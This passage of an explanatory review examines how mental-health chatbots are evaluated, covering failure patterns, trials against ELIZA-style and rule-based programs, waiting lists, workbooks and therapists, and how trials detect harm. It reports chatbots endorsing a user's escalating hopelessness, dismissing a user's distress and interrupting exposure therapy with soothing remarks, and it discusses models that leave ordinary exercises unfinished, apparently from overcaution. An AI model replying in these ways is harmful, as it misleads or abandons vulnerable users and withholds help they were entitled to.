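| Empathy fatigue: early warmth turns into mechanical acknowledgement | 12 |
| Blurred boundaries: encourages dependence or inappropriate closeness | 9 |
| Harmful guidance: gives unsafe advice | 6 |
| Damaged trust: repeatedly dismisses the user or changes the subject | 6 |

The researchers found 23 recurring patterns in these conversations and gave designers advice on each. In one, the chatbot offers reassurance, such as "Things will get better", before finding out how much danger the user is in. In another, it comes to treat repeated signs of crisis as routine.

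In their example of a validation spiral, the user starts out feeling down. By the fifth turn the user thinks everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot calls it "understandable to feel that way". At the twelfth turn the user sees no point in continuing. The chatbot replies, "I hear how hopeless you're feeling right now. That exhaustion is valid," though the user's message doesn't mention exhaustion. The generic reply and the endorsing reply are nearly the same here, because the chatbot keeps giving the same approval while what it approves of gets worse. Under a loose rubric for empathy, every reply would probably get full marks.

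The counts can't be read as rates, because the search was designed to find failures. The automatic detector was also weakest on mechanical replies ("empathy fatigue"). On human-labelled segments, it found 61% of these cases, and 36% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Three practitioners who read 12 of the transcripts were also unsure about this fault, disagreeing over subtle cases. All three found the validation spirals concerning and rated their severity 3.8 out of 5 on average.

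Some of the advice could make chatbots more generic. Chandra and colleagues suggest requiring chatbots to offer a coping suggestion after a set number of validating replies, and to offer hope when hopelessness persists. These rules would break the spiral, but users might find the required responses as mechanical as the ones they replaced.

### Does safety training disrupt therapy?

In an April 2026 paper, Suhas and colleagues argue that common quality measures miss what matters in therapy, and that training meant to make chatbots safe can make them worse therapists. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In an earlier comparison of real and synthetic therapy dialogues, the group found nearly identical readability scores (88.1 and 89.2). But the dialogues differed significantly in things clinicians care about, such as how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress,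 so readability evidently can't stand in for clinical quality.

The new experiment used scenes from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until it becomes bearable. Four models wrote the therapist's next reply, and three language models graded it. Three of the four models scored 1.00 for acknowledging distress at nearly every level of severity. But in the most severe scenes, all of them showed the same kind of gap between their scores for acknowledging distress and for replying in a way that suited the therapy.

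In one scene, a patient relives a car crash. The reference reply is "SUDS level?", a request to rate the distress. Qwen and Gemini instead told the patient that they were safe and should breathe slowly, which interrupts the memory that the patient is supposed to face. Gemini sometimes went further and responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency. The reference reply shows a risk in measuring genericness. It would fit any patient and expresses no sympathy, so both rubrics in the worked example would score it poorly, even though the protocol calls for it at that moment in this treatment.

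The graders disagreed about which replies were appropriate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. No clinician rated any reply, so there is no independent way to tell which grader was more accurate. The collapse in the most severe scenes is based on only six scenes, and the paper reports Sonnet's appropriateness score for them as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

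The claim about safety training is much weaker, because the study didn't compare any model with a version of itself that lacked such training. Safety training may well cause the soothing replies, but a model that had never learned how prolonged exposure works would make the same mistakes. A convincing test would give the same instructions to one model before and after its safety training, and have clinicians rate the replies blind.

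A second experiment, on exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts, doesn't fill the gap. Suhas and colleagues added lines such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 harmless exercises. Qwen and Gemini, which had often interrupted the trauma scenes, continued without reacting to the added lines. Sonnet, the best model in the trauma scenes, added safety remarks in 9 of the 29. The researchers describe this as the same pattern in a second kind of therapy, but only the small OpenAI model did badly in both experiments. It left some of the altered exercises unfinished, which the researchers attribute to safety training, although it had also left 8% of the ordinary exercises unfinished.

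It is also doubtful that Sonnet's remarks were a fault. The therapists in Scholich's study said they would ask directly about plans and means when a user mentioned suicide. Under VERA-MH's rubric, failing to ask about safety when there are signs of suicide risk has high potential for harm. A reply that went straight on with the exercise could therefore pass as "robust" in one evaluation and get the worst rating in VERA-MH.

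## Randomised trials against rule-based chatbots

Benchmarks and simulations can compare the quality of chatbots' replies, but finding out whether better replies help people more requires an experiment on people. A few teams have randomly assigned people to either a simple rule-based chatbot or a more sophisticated program. Users tend to prefer the more sophisticated program and feel better understood by it, but they don't clearly improve more. Most of these trials had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't show how much either program helped.

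### Three trials of MYLO against ELIZA

MYLO, the program that 24 young Australians tried for four weeks, is rule-based. Like ELIZA, it searches each message for key terms, but its questions come from a different school of therapy, the method of levels, in which the therapist keeps asking about the process of the client's thinking so that the client notices conflicts between their goals. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a conversation with a user whose mother is ill. MYLO picks out one word and asks, "You mentioned a feeling – 'sad' – how is that right now?" When the user writes of feeling helpless, it asks why this is important. These are templates with a slot, much like ELIZA's. A trial of MYLO against ELIZA therefore tests which set of stock questions works better and does not measure what real understanding would add.

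In all three trials, people had a single conversation about a problem that was bothering them. They rated their distress from 0 to 10 beforehand, straight afterwards and two weeks later. The first trial, *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues, 2013), took place in a laboratory with 48 students. Distress fell in both groups, and the difference between them was small (0.31 standard deviations). Students who used MYLO gave higher ratings for helpfulness and considered their problems closer to being resolved than the other group did.

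Bird and colleagues moved the experiment online. Of the 213 students and university staff who completed the first questionnaire, 171 received either MYLO or ELIZA. Average distress fell from 6.42 to 5.12 straight after MYLO and from 6.34 to 5.47 straight after ELIZA, but the difference between the programs was not significant. Users again found MYLO more helpful, and they used it for an average of 13 minutes, compared with 5 for ELIZA. The researchers had suggested at least 15 minutes, but only 7% of ELIZA conversations lasted longer than that. Only 67 people completed the questionnaire two weeks later, so the trial provides little evidence about lasting effects.

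Warren Mansell, who developed MYLO, was an author of both student trials but not of the third. Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) reported that trial in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*. They recruited 112 people aged 51 to 90 from the University of the Third Age, a movement that offers learning to retired people. None had a current diagnosis of a mental disorder. The researchers gave ELIZA the same screen layout as MYLO so that people would judge the conversation and not the design, and suggested a maximum of 20 minutes.

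| Average | MYLO | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before (0 to 10) | 6.17 | 6.02 |
| Distress straight after | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| Distress two weeks later | 3.21 | 4.23 |
| Depression, anxiety and stress before (0 to 63) | 27.06 | 28.51 |
| Depression, anxiety and stress two weeks later | 16.13 | 17.19 |
| Helpfulness, rated straight after (0 to 10) | 2.94 | 1.43 |
| Willingness to use it again, rated straight after (0 to 10) | 4.21 | 2.45 |
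| Minutes of conversation | 24 | 15 |

Distress fell by 2.96 points with MYLO and by 1.79 with ELIZA, about 60% as much. The evidence that MYLO did better is weak. Averaged over the three ratings, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). The test of whether distress changed differently with the two programs was significant (p = 0.04), but the choice of program accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The one-point gap at two weeks had a p-value of 0.05, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three time points. On the longer questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, ELIZA's group improved slightly more, as it did in Bird and colleagues' trial.

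These averages come from the 47 people in each group who answered all three times. They leave out 12 of the 59 people assigned to MYLO and 6 of the 53 assigned to ELIZA. If the missing people started at their group's average and did not improve, the gap at two weeks shrinks from 1.0 points to about 0.6. Nobody knows how they fared, but the result depends so much on them that it is weak evidence.

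Still, the differences in distress favoured MYLO in all three trials, so a small real advantage is plausible. Using final scores alone, researchers would need about 330 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, and none of the trials had that many.

### Why this does not prove that ELIZA works

Distress fell 60% as much with the program from 1966 as with the much newer one. Some of each fall might have happened without any program, so the older program's benefit may not be 60% of the newer one's. The table shows what the third trial would imply under four assumptions about how much distress would have fallen anyway.

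| Fall without any program | Fall due to MYLO | Fall due to ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96 | 1.79 |
| 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.79 |
| 1.79 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 0.46 | −0.71 |

The trial can estimate only MYLO's advantage over ELIZA, which is 1.17 points in every row. ELIZA itself could have helped people substantially, had no effect or, if its questions annoyed them enough, done harm.

Distress would probably have fallen anyway. Some problems resolve on their own within two weeks. As with Spring Health's testers, people also tend to volunteer when they feel bad, and their later ratings drift back towards normal (regression to the mean). Bennion and colleagues raise both possibilities and recommend that future trials include an untreated group.

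Bird and colleagues reply that regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for improvement straight after a conversation that lasted ten minutes on average. That is reasonable, and in the third trial most of the fall in distress did come straight away. But the questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress covers the past week, which a short conversation can't change. Scores still fell by about 15% in both groups between the start and end of a single sitting in Bird and colleagues' trial, and by more than a quarter within about a day in the third trial. The conversation may have changed how people remembered the week, or people may give milder answers the second time they see the same questions. The fall in distress ratings could be exaggerated in the same way.

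Attention and expectation may also have contributed. Someone who describes a problem, believing that this will help, may feel somewhat better whatever the program replies, or even if it doesn't reply. Gaffney and colleagues found that students with higher hopes for computer-based help rated MYLO as more helpful and their problems as better resolved.

MYLO's advantage might also come from keeping people writing for longer. In the third trial, distress fell immediately by about 0.10 points per minute of conversation in both groups, which fits this explanation. The student trial doesn't fit it, because ELIZA's users spent less than 40% as long in conversation as MYLO's, but their distress immediately fell two thirds as much. This suggests much of the fall had little to do with the conversation.

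Users found neither program very helpful. On a 10-point scale, they gave ELIZA an average of 1.43, close to the lowest possible rating, and MYLO 2.94. Both programs also scored below the usual average on a standard usability scale. It is therefore easier for a chatbot to beat ELIZA on user ratings than on reducing distress, because distress seems to improve a good deal even with a program that users find nearly useless.

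### Woebot with and without a language model

The MYLO trials compared two sets of rules, but Woebot's makers came closer to testing what a language model adds. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes how they randomly assigned 160 American adults to one of two versions of the app for two weeks in October 2023. One used prewritten replies, as Woebot had when the BBC tested it. In the other, a language model composed some replies. Both offered the same exercises in challenging negative thoughts and noting things to be grateful for. Neither the participants nor the trial's statistician knew who had which version.

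When a user described a problem, Woebot summarised it and asked whether it had understood. Users of the generative version confirmed that it had for 286 of 292 problems (98%), compared with 178 of 258 (69%) for the rules-based version. But the other results were similar or favoured the rules-based version.

| | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understood, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
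| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

People felt much better understood but were not more satisfied, probably because misunderstandings were too rare to matter much. The rules-based version got 80 problems wrong among 79 users, so each person was misunderstood about once on average in two weeks and some 340 exchanges. Woebot also asked for confirmation, which gave users a chance to object. One misunderstanding of this kind is a small annoyance, much less serious than the compliment the BBC received in reply to an account of rape.

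The test of understanding was also easy to pass. In the researchers' example, a user reports a stressful day and then writes "I'm depressed." Woebot answers, "It sounds like the stress of the day has left you feeling down", and asks whether that is right. The user replies, "pretty much", which counts as a success. ELIZA could probably manage such a simple reflection too. The 98% is evidence that the model could restate a problem accurately, but not that users learned anything from the restatement.

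Users may not have noticed which version they had. At the end, 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, but only 34% of the rules-based group did. If everyone had to choose between the two, about two thirds of each group thought they were using generative AI, so their guesses were unrelated to the truth and the blinding was excellent. This also suggests that the language model affected the experience less than the gap between 98% and 69% implies, perhaps because it worked within a script. Software checked everything that went into or came out of the model, so no user exchanged messages with it directly.

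The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and the researchers did not design it for statistical tests. If everyone answered the satisfaction questionnaire, a rough calculation from the published averages puts the true difference probably between 2.4 points in favour of the rule-based chatbot and 1.4 points in favour of the language model. A large gain in satisfaction from the language model is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The researchers did not report whether participants' depression or anxiety improved.

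Company authorship is more of a concern for some findings than for others. A company adding generative AI to its product would presumably like to report that users prefer it, so the flat results for satisfaction and bond are fairly credible. The claim that the safety rules worked perfectly deserves more scepticism. Members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found no violations, but the rules covered only medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. When one user wrote only that they were hungover, the model replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The reviewers marked the reply as undesirable, but it broke none of the rules. To someone ashamed of drinking again after three weeks, it would be dismissive, much as "Don't be silly" would be.

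The main limitation of this result is the model's age. The generative version relied mainly on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022, and current models write far better. A newer model might widen the gap in satisfaction. But there is almost no room to improve on 98%, so a new trial would need a harder test of understanding.

### What reflections add to a stop-smoking chatbot

The cleanest way to test whether specific replies help is to keep a chatbot's questions the same and change only how it responds to the answers. Researchers in Toronto came close to this with MIBot, a chatbot for smokers who are ambivalent about quitting. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes four versions, all built on five questions, such as what the smoker likes most about smoking and what they would like to change. The first version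 replied to each answer with "Thank you". The other three used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate a reflection of what the smoker had written. The third version had a better reflection generator than the second, and the fourth also asked more follow-up questions.

Smokers rated their confidence that they could quit, from 0 to 10, before the conversation and a week later. They also rated the chatbot's empathy on a 50-point scale developed for rating doctors. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a much later version that runs entirely on GPT-4o, shown in the last row of the table.

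| Version | Smokers | Confidence before | Confidence a week later | Average rise | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and "Thank you" | 52 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 31.5 |
| With reflections | 98 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 33.1 |
| With better reflections | 99 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 35.3 |
| With better reflections and more questions | 100 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 36.2 |
| Fully generative | 106 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 42 |

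Reflections made the chatbot seem more empathetic if they were good enough. The first generator's gain over "Thank you" was not significant, but the gains of the next two versions were. The effect on confidence is much less clear. Confidence rose about three quarters as much in smokers who received only thanks as in those who used the best of the 2023 versions, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). With groups of this size, the data are compatible with reflections adding nothing or doubling the rise. Brown and colleagues conclude that just asking the questions achieves most of the effect on confidence. This is a sensible reading, but there was no untreated group, so the questions may not have caused the rise either.

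They also point out that only the longest version significantly raised smokers' readiness to quit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because readiness rose by the same 0.4 points with the version that only gave thanks. Only the first rise was significant largely because the longest version had nearly twice as many smokers. Ratings of how important it was to quit differed more, rising by 0.7 points with the longest version and 0.3 with the thanks. The share of smokers who tried to quit in the following week showed no clear pattern, at 35% for the thanks and between 25% and 38% for the three versions with reflections.

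None of these comparisons was randomised. The team tested each version on a separate group of paid volunteers as it became ready, between July and November 2022, so the groups may have differed from the start. Comparing the rises in confidence can therefore mislead, as the final row of the table shows. The fully generative chatbot had the biggest rise, but its smokers also began with the lowest confidence, and a week later they were no more confident than those who had received only thanks. Both studies mainly selected smokers whose confidence was 5 or lower, and regression to the mean would raise such low scores even without a chatbot. Ali and colleagues warn that the rises are not directly comparable and plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital tool.

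Specific replies also risk contradicting the smoker, which a stock reply such as "Thank you" can't do. One smoker wrote that stopping abruptly was their best approach, and MIBot replied, "A smoker can't really do that". The most common error was to misstate what the smoker clearly wanted, for example by implying that someone who hoped to quit would rather carry on. The paper reports poor reflections in 52 of 349 conversations, but 52 is also the number of smokers whose chatbot made no reflections, so the figure looks like a mistake and the true rate is unclear. Current models make such errors less often, and occasionally wrong reflections may still be better than none, particularly since MIBot usually asked whether its reflection had made sense.

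In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation*, He, Basar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 153 smokers to one of two scripted chatbots, one motivational and one neutral. Brown and colleagues report that the two did not differ significantly in engagement, alliance or perceived empathy. In the same group's later trial, a confrontational chatbot scored lower on empathy than a motivational one (2.94 versus 3.59 out of 5). Together, the trials suggest that confronting people does more harm than scripted reflections do good, which resembles what Greville-Harris and colleagues found with a live experimenter. Brown and colleagues suspect that the prewritten reflections in the 2022 trial were too generic to help. If so, a chatbot that generates good reflections might do better than a neutral one, and a trial that randomised smokers between MIBot's versions could test this.

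### Why pooling separate trials is weaker

Few trials have randomised people between a rule-based and a generative chatbot, so reviewers have compared the two indirectly. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies published between 2020 and 2025. The control groups received nothing, a self-help book or human care. The table gives the average benefit over these controls in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

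| | Rule-based | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The language models have higher average effects, but their intervals run from serious harm to very large benefit. Only the rule-based effect on depression is statistically significant. This doesn't show that rule-based programs work better, because the intervals for language models are wide enough to include every plausible value for the rule-based programs. Du and colleagues conclude that robust evidence for language models was lacking, which doesn't mean that they don't work.

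Even with narrower intervals, results from different trials would not be directly comparable, because random assignment only makes the groups within a trial comparable. In the invented example from the beginning, the rule-based program beats the waiting list by 3 points, and the new therapy product beats the booklet by 3 points. A reviewer who saw only these results would call the program and the product equally effective, although the product is a point better. The trials may also differ in how ill the participants were, how long they used the chatbot and what they expected of it. Language models arrived later, so their users may have had higher expectations.

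Reviewers can adjust for some of these differences, but 15 studies are too few to separate them all. Reviewers also tend to leave out the most relevant evidence. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 randomised trials in adolescents and young adults and found consistent benefits from chatbots that select stored replies, but inconclusive results for generative ones. They excluded any trial whose control group used another chatbot, which is reasonable for estimating whether chatbots help at all, but removes the trials that compare one kind directly with another. A newer meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, reports a moderate benefit for depression and practically none for anxiety. It pools these chatbots as a group, so its figures don't show whether rule-based chatbots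 or language models work better.

Recent trials have mostly used comparators other than rule-based chatbots. For example, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, April 2026) compared a generative therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with a group that only completed questionnaires. This design measures what a specialised product adds over the chatbot people already have, but not what either adds over a simple program.

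An older Chinese trial of Emohaa included both a rule-based chatbot and a waiting list. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, describes Emohaa as combining scripted exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy with a second chatbot, partly driven by a language model, that guides people in writing about their emotions. Comparison with the waiting list gives an estimate of each program's effect, which the MYLO and Woebot trials could not provide. But the full system adds a writing activity as well as a language model, so if it did better than the scripted exercises alone, the reason could be either the generated replies or a benefit from writing about emotions that doesn't depend on the replies.

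## Randomised trials against waiting lists, workbooks, ordinary chatbots and therapists

Chatbots built on language models have outperformed waiting lists, but one app reduced symptoms no more than a PDF workbook did, and two trials against ChatGPT gave different results. Few of these trials would have detected a chatbot dismissing someone, though most would have detected a rise in average symptoms.

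### Therabot against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on material that experts had written to reflect cognitive behavioural therapy. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that they recruited 210 adults through adverts on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users for four weeks, and they could still start conversations themselves for another four. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did.

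The figures the university publicised are harder to interpret. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives average falls of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These are changes among Therabot's users, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, likens the results to outpatient therapy, but no therapist treated anyone in the trial, so that comparison relies on studies of other patients.

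The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental-health research, lists three explanations the researchers offered for Therabot's success: its basis in established therapies, its constant availability, and its natural, personalised replies. The trial can't show which of these mattered, because people on the waiting list got none of them. ChatGPT is also always available and writes natural replies. A waiting list may also make a treatment look better than it is, if people promised help put off looking for it elsewhere.

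Jacobson told an FDA meeting that staff had monitored all Therabot messages in near real time and intervened when necessary, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). This was a sensible precaution, but the trial therefore tested a chatbot with human supervision, which ordinary chatbot users lack.

### The same therapy in an app and a PDF

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to a chatbot app or a digital workbook for six weeks. The app, Limbic Care, taught CBT exercises through conversation and offered open-ended chat. The control group's workbook presented the same course as static pages with blank boxes. The researchers paid people for completing surveys but not for using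 either product.

| Average over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People used the app nearly four times as long as the workbook but improved no more. The trial was large enough to make a big advantage for the app on depression unlikely. Over six weeks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 points in the workbook's favour to 0.9 points in the app's. Users found the app easier to use and considerably more personal, but not significantly more useful, and they were not significantly more satisfied with it.

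Much of the improvement in both groups would probably have happened anyway, because 16 minutes with a PDF is unlikely to have lowered depression scores by nearly 3 points. (The true time is a little longer, because a tenth of the workbook group printed the PDF.) McFadyen and colleagues think the materials did some good, because scores fell more than is typical for waiting lists and people who spent longer with either product improved faster. But people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up with exercises. The randomised comparison is better evidence of whether spending more time helps, and the extra 45 minutes made no detectable difference.

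### ChatMind, Nancy and ChatGPT

Two trials tested whether a specialised chatbot does better than ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues studied 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, for three weeks. They asked 44 to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards what they want. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, treating it as a therapy chatbot. The remaining 43 only answered questionnaires.

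Zhu, Gu and colleagues randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms to one of four groups for 28 days (*Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, preprint, August 2026). The groups were Nancy, which runs on a language model specialised for counselling; ChatGPT; an educational e-book; and a waiting list.

The table shows how many more points depression scores fell with the specialised chatbot than with each comparator. All figures use the same 27-point scale.

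| Chatbot | Against waiting or no treatment | Against a workbook or e-book | Against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic Care | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested |
| ChatMind | 2.7 | Not tested | 0.2 |
| Nancy | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

Nancy significantly outperformed ChatGPT and ChatMind did not, but the two results are compatible. The ChatMind trial was so small that its confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, a range that includes Nancy's 2.1-point advantage. Kuta and colleagues planned to recruit only enough people to detect a very large effect, so their finding of no significant difference leaves open whether either chatbot is better.

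The specialised chatbots did about equally well against no treatment in the two trials, but ChatGPT did not. It did 2.5 points better than no treatment in the ChatMind trial but, by subtraction, only about 0.8 points better than waiting in the Nancy trial. Chance could also explain this difference. If it doesn't, a plausible reason is how people used ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues told participants what to talk about and for how long, and sent reminders twice a week, so that using an ordinary chatbot became a course of sessions. In the ChatGPT group, 62% completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group. The trials also differed in language, symptom severity and the specialised product.

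Nancy's e-book group did about 2.9 points worse than the waiting list on depression and about 1.5 points worse on anxiety, which needs explaining before anyone relies on the other results. The depression gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps people resented getting a book when others got a chatbot, or dropouts distorted the averages. Reporting a 5.8-point advantage over "psychoeducation" would be misleading, since about half of it comes from the e-book group doing worse than people who received nothing.

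Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT almost equally for empathy (35.5 and 34.9), even though Nancy reduced symptoms more. A trial that measured only whether users felt understood would therefore have missed Nancy's advantage. The reverse happened in the trials against rule-based chatbots, where users tended to prefer one program without clearly improving more.

### Against human therapists

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) compares language models directly with therapists. The researchers gave 227 people a live session with a plain language model, the same model with an added "cognitive layer", or a licensed therapist. The layer is Limbic's software for working out what a user needs and steering the model towards suitable techniques. Twenty-two clinicians rated the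 transcripts on a standard scale of skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, without knowing who had conducted each session.

The augmented models scored 43% higher than the plain ones, and higher than the therapists on every aspect of competence. The comparison with the plain models is easier to interpret, because the underlying models were the same and only the added layer differed. According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, only six therapists took part, and they had to work entirely by text. Six other therapists might have done better or worse. The clinicians rated the augmented models above the therapists, but the ratings from people in the sessions did not differ significantly between the two.

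This trial compared the quality of sessions, not recovery. Rollwage and colleagues studied recovery separately, using records from people who used Limbic's app. They found that 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. They did not randomise exposure, so the layer may not have caused the gap.

The app in the workbook trial used the same kind of layer but reduced symptoms no more than the PDF workbook did, possibly because most participants barely encountered the layer. It is most active in the app's guided sessions, and only 94 of the 322 app users in the analysis had completed any. But anxiety and depression fell no faster in those 94 than in people who had made real use of the workbook, although their everyday functioning improved more. Delivering therapy skilfully, as judged from a transcript, may therefore add less to recovery than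 clinicians would expect.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, does measure symptoms in a comparison with therapists. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety fell by 2.17 points more with the AI than with group therapy, and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting, so outperforming it was no harder than outperforming the waiting list. Without the waiting-list group, the AI's advantage over group therapy would have looked far more impressive.

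### How the trials looked for harm

| Trial | How researchers looked for harm | Could it detect dismissive or generic replies? | Could it detect worsening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Staff monitored every message | Yes, if staff recognised them | Yes, from questionnaires |
| Limbic Care | Weekly question about new health problems, and optional ratings of conversations | Only as "unhelpful" or "harmful" | Yes, every week |
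| ChatMind | No question about harm among its measures | No | Only in people who answered at the end |
| Nancy | No measure of harm among the outcomes in its abstract | Indirectly, through ratings of empathy | Yes, from questionnaires |
| Rollwage and colleagues | Clinicians rated how well each session avoided harm | Yes, in the clinicians' judgement | No, after a single session |
| Shoshani and colleagues | No separate measure of harm among the main outcomes | Indirectly, through ratings of alliance | Yes, from questionnaires |

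Kuta and colleagues write that participants in their ChatMind trial reported no adverse events in three weeks. In the workbook trial, researchers asked every week about new physical or mental health problems, and 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one. Some people would be expected to have illness or bad news in three weeks even while using ChatMind, so the lack of reports is mostly because participants weren't asked.

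The weekly question in the workbook trial was good at recording events but poor at connecting them to the chatbot. App users reported 190 events, and only one report criticised the app, for failing to relieve stress at work. Someone whom the chatbot had brushed off might not consider that a "health event". Therabot's staff could have spotted such an exchange by reading users' messages, but they had no messages from the waiting list, so this kind of monitoring can't show whether users had more crises than people who were waiting.

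Limbic Care also let users rate conversations as helpful, unhelpful or harmful. McFadyen and colleagues report 1,222 rated conversations, of which 615 were helpful, 105 unhelpful and one harmful. These add up to only 721, and they don't explain the other 501. About 15% of the 721 were unhelpful, compared with the published 9%. The unhelpful category could include generic replies, dismissive ones and technical faults, so asking users for their reasons would have been valuable.

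A therapist reviewed the one conversation that a user had called harmful and judged the chatbot's behaviour benign. The therapist may well have been right, but a reviewer can't determine how the conversation felt to the user. Researchers would do better to report both judgements and count the disagreements.

Dropout can hide harm as well. The ChatMind paper gives inconsistent dropout figures. According to the text, 92 people completed the final survey, including 64% of the ChatMind group. The table of participants implies that 71 did, including only 34% of the ChatMind group. If the table is right, the final scores come from about 15 of ChatMind's 44 users, and the statistical model estimates the rest.

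### An average improvement can hide people who got worse

Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot and 100 wait, and that researchers measure the change in everybody's depression score.

| | Chatbot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| People who improve | 90, by 4 points each | 95, by 2 points each |
| People who get worse | 10, by 6 points each | 5, by 6 points each |
| Average improvement | (90 × 4 − 10 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3.0 | (95 × 2 − 5 × 6) ÷ 100 = 1.6 |

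The chatbot group does better by 1.4 points on average, but twice as many of its users get worse. Reporting only the averages would make the chatbot look like a success. Even a trial that counted the people who got worse might be too small to detect the increase. If scores vary about as much as in the workbook trial, researchers need about 150 people per group to detect the average difference reliably, but about 430 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who get worse. None of these trials had groups that large.

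Individual results in real trials vary similarly around the average. In the workbook trial, app users' depression scores fell by an average of 2.67 points, with a standard deviation of 4.09. If the changes followed a bell curve, between a fifth and a quarter of users finished with a higher score than they started with, and 3 or 4% finished at least 5 points higher. The same calculation gives slightly higher figures for the workbook, which is mildly reassuring about the app. These are only estimates, which the researchers could replace by publishing the actual counts for each group. Dartmouth writes that "all participants using Therabot experienced a marked reduction in symptoms". That presumably refers to the average in each diagnostic group, because it would be very surprising if all 106 people had improved.

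Some choices in the analysis can also remove the people who matter most for safety. In their exploratory analyses, McFadyen and colleagues dropped nine people whose scores had changed extremely, because they considered such changes probably measurement error. On the depression scale, this would exclude anyone who got worse by about 10 points or more. The main results included these people. But the trial had already turned away anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, so it provides little evidence about the people a dismissive chatbot could hurt most.

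### What the FDA's advisers said about controls

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should seek for a prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults. The committee felt that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls", according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The longer summary records support for stronger comparators, fewer exclusions and outcomes beyond the usual depression questionnaire. Members also wanted to know how often a device misses a safety problem, and measuring that requires checking for problems it missed.

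For versions sold without a prescription, the committee wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. Limbic ran both trials of its own technology. Researchers have not settled on a standard comparator. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found ten studies of language models supporting treatment, only four of them prospective. The comparators ranged from human therapists to no comparator at all.

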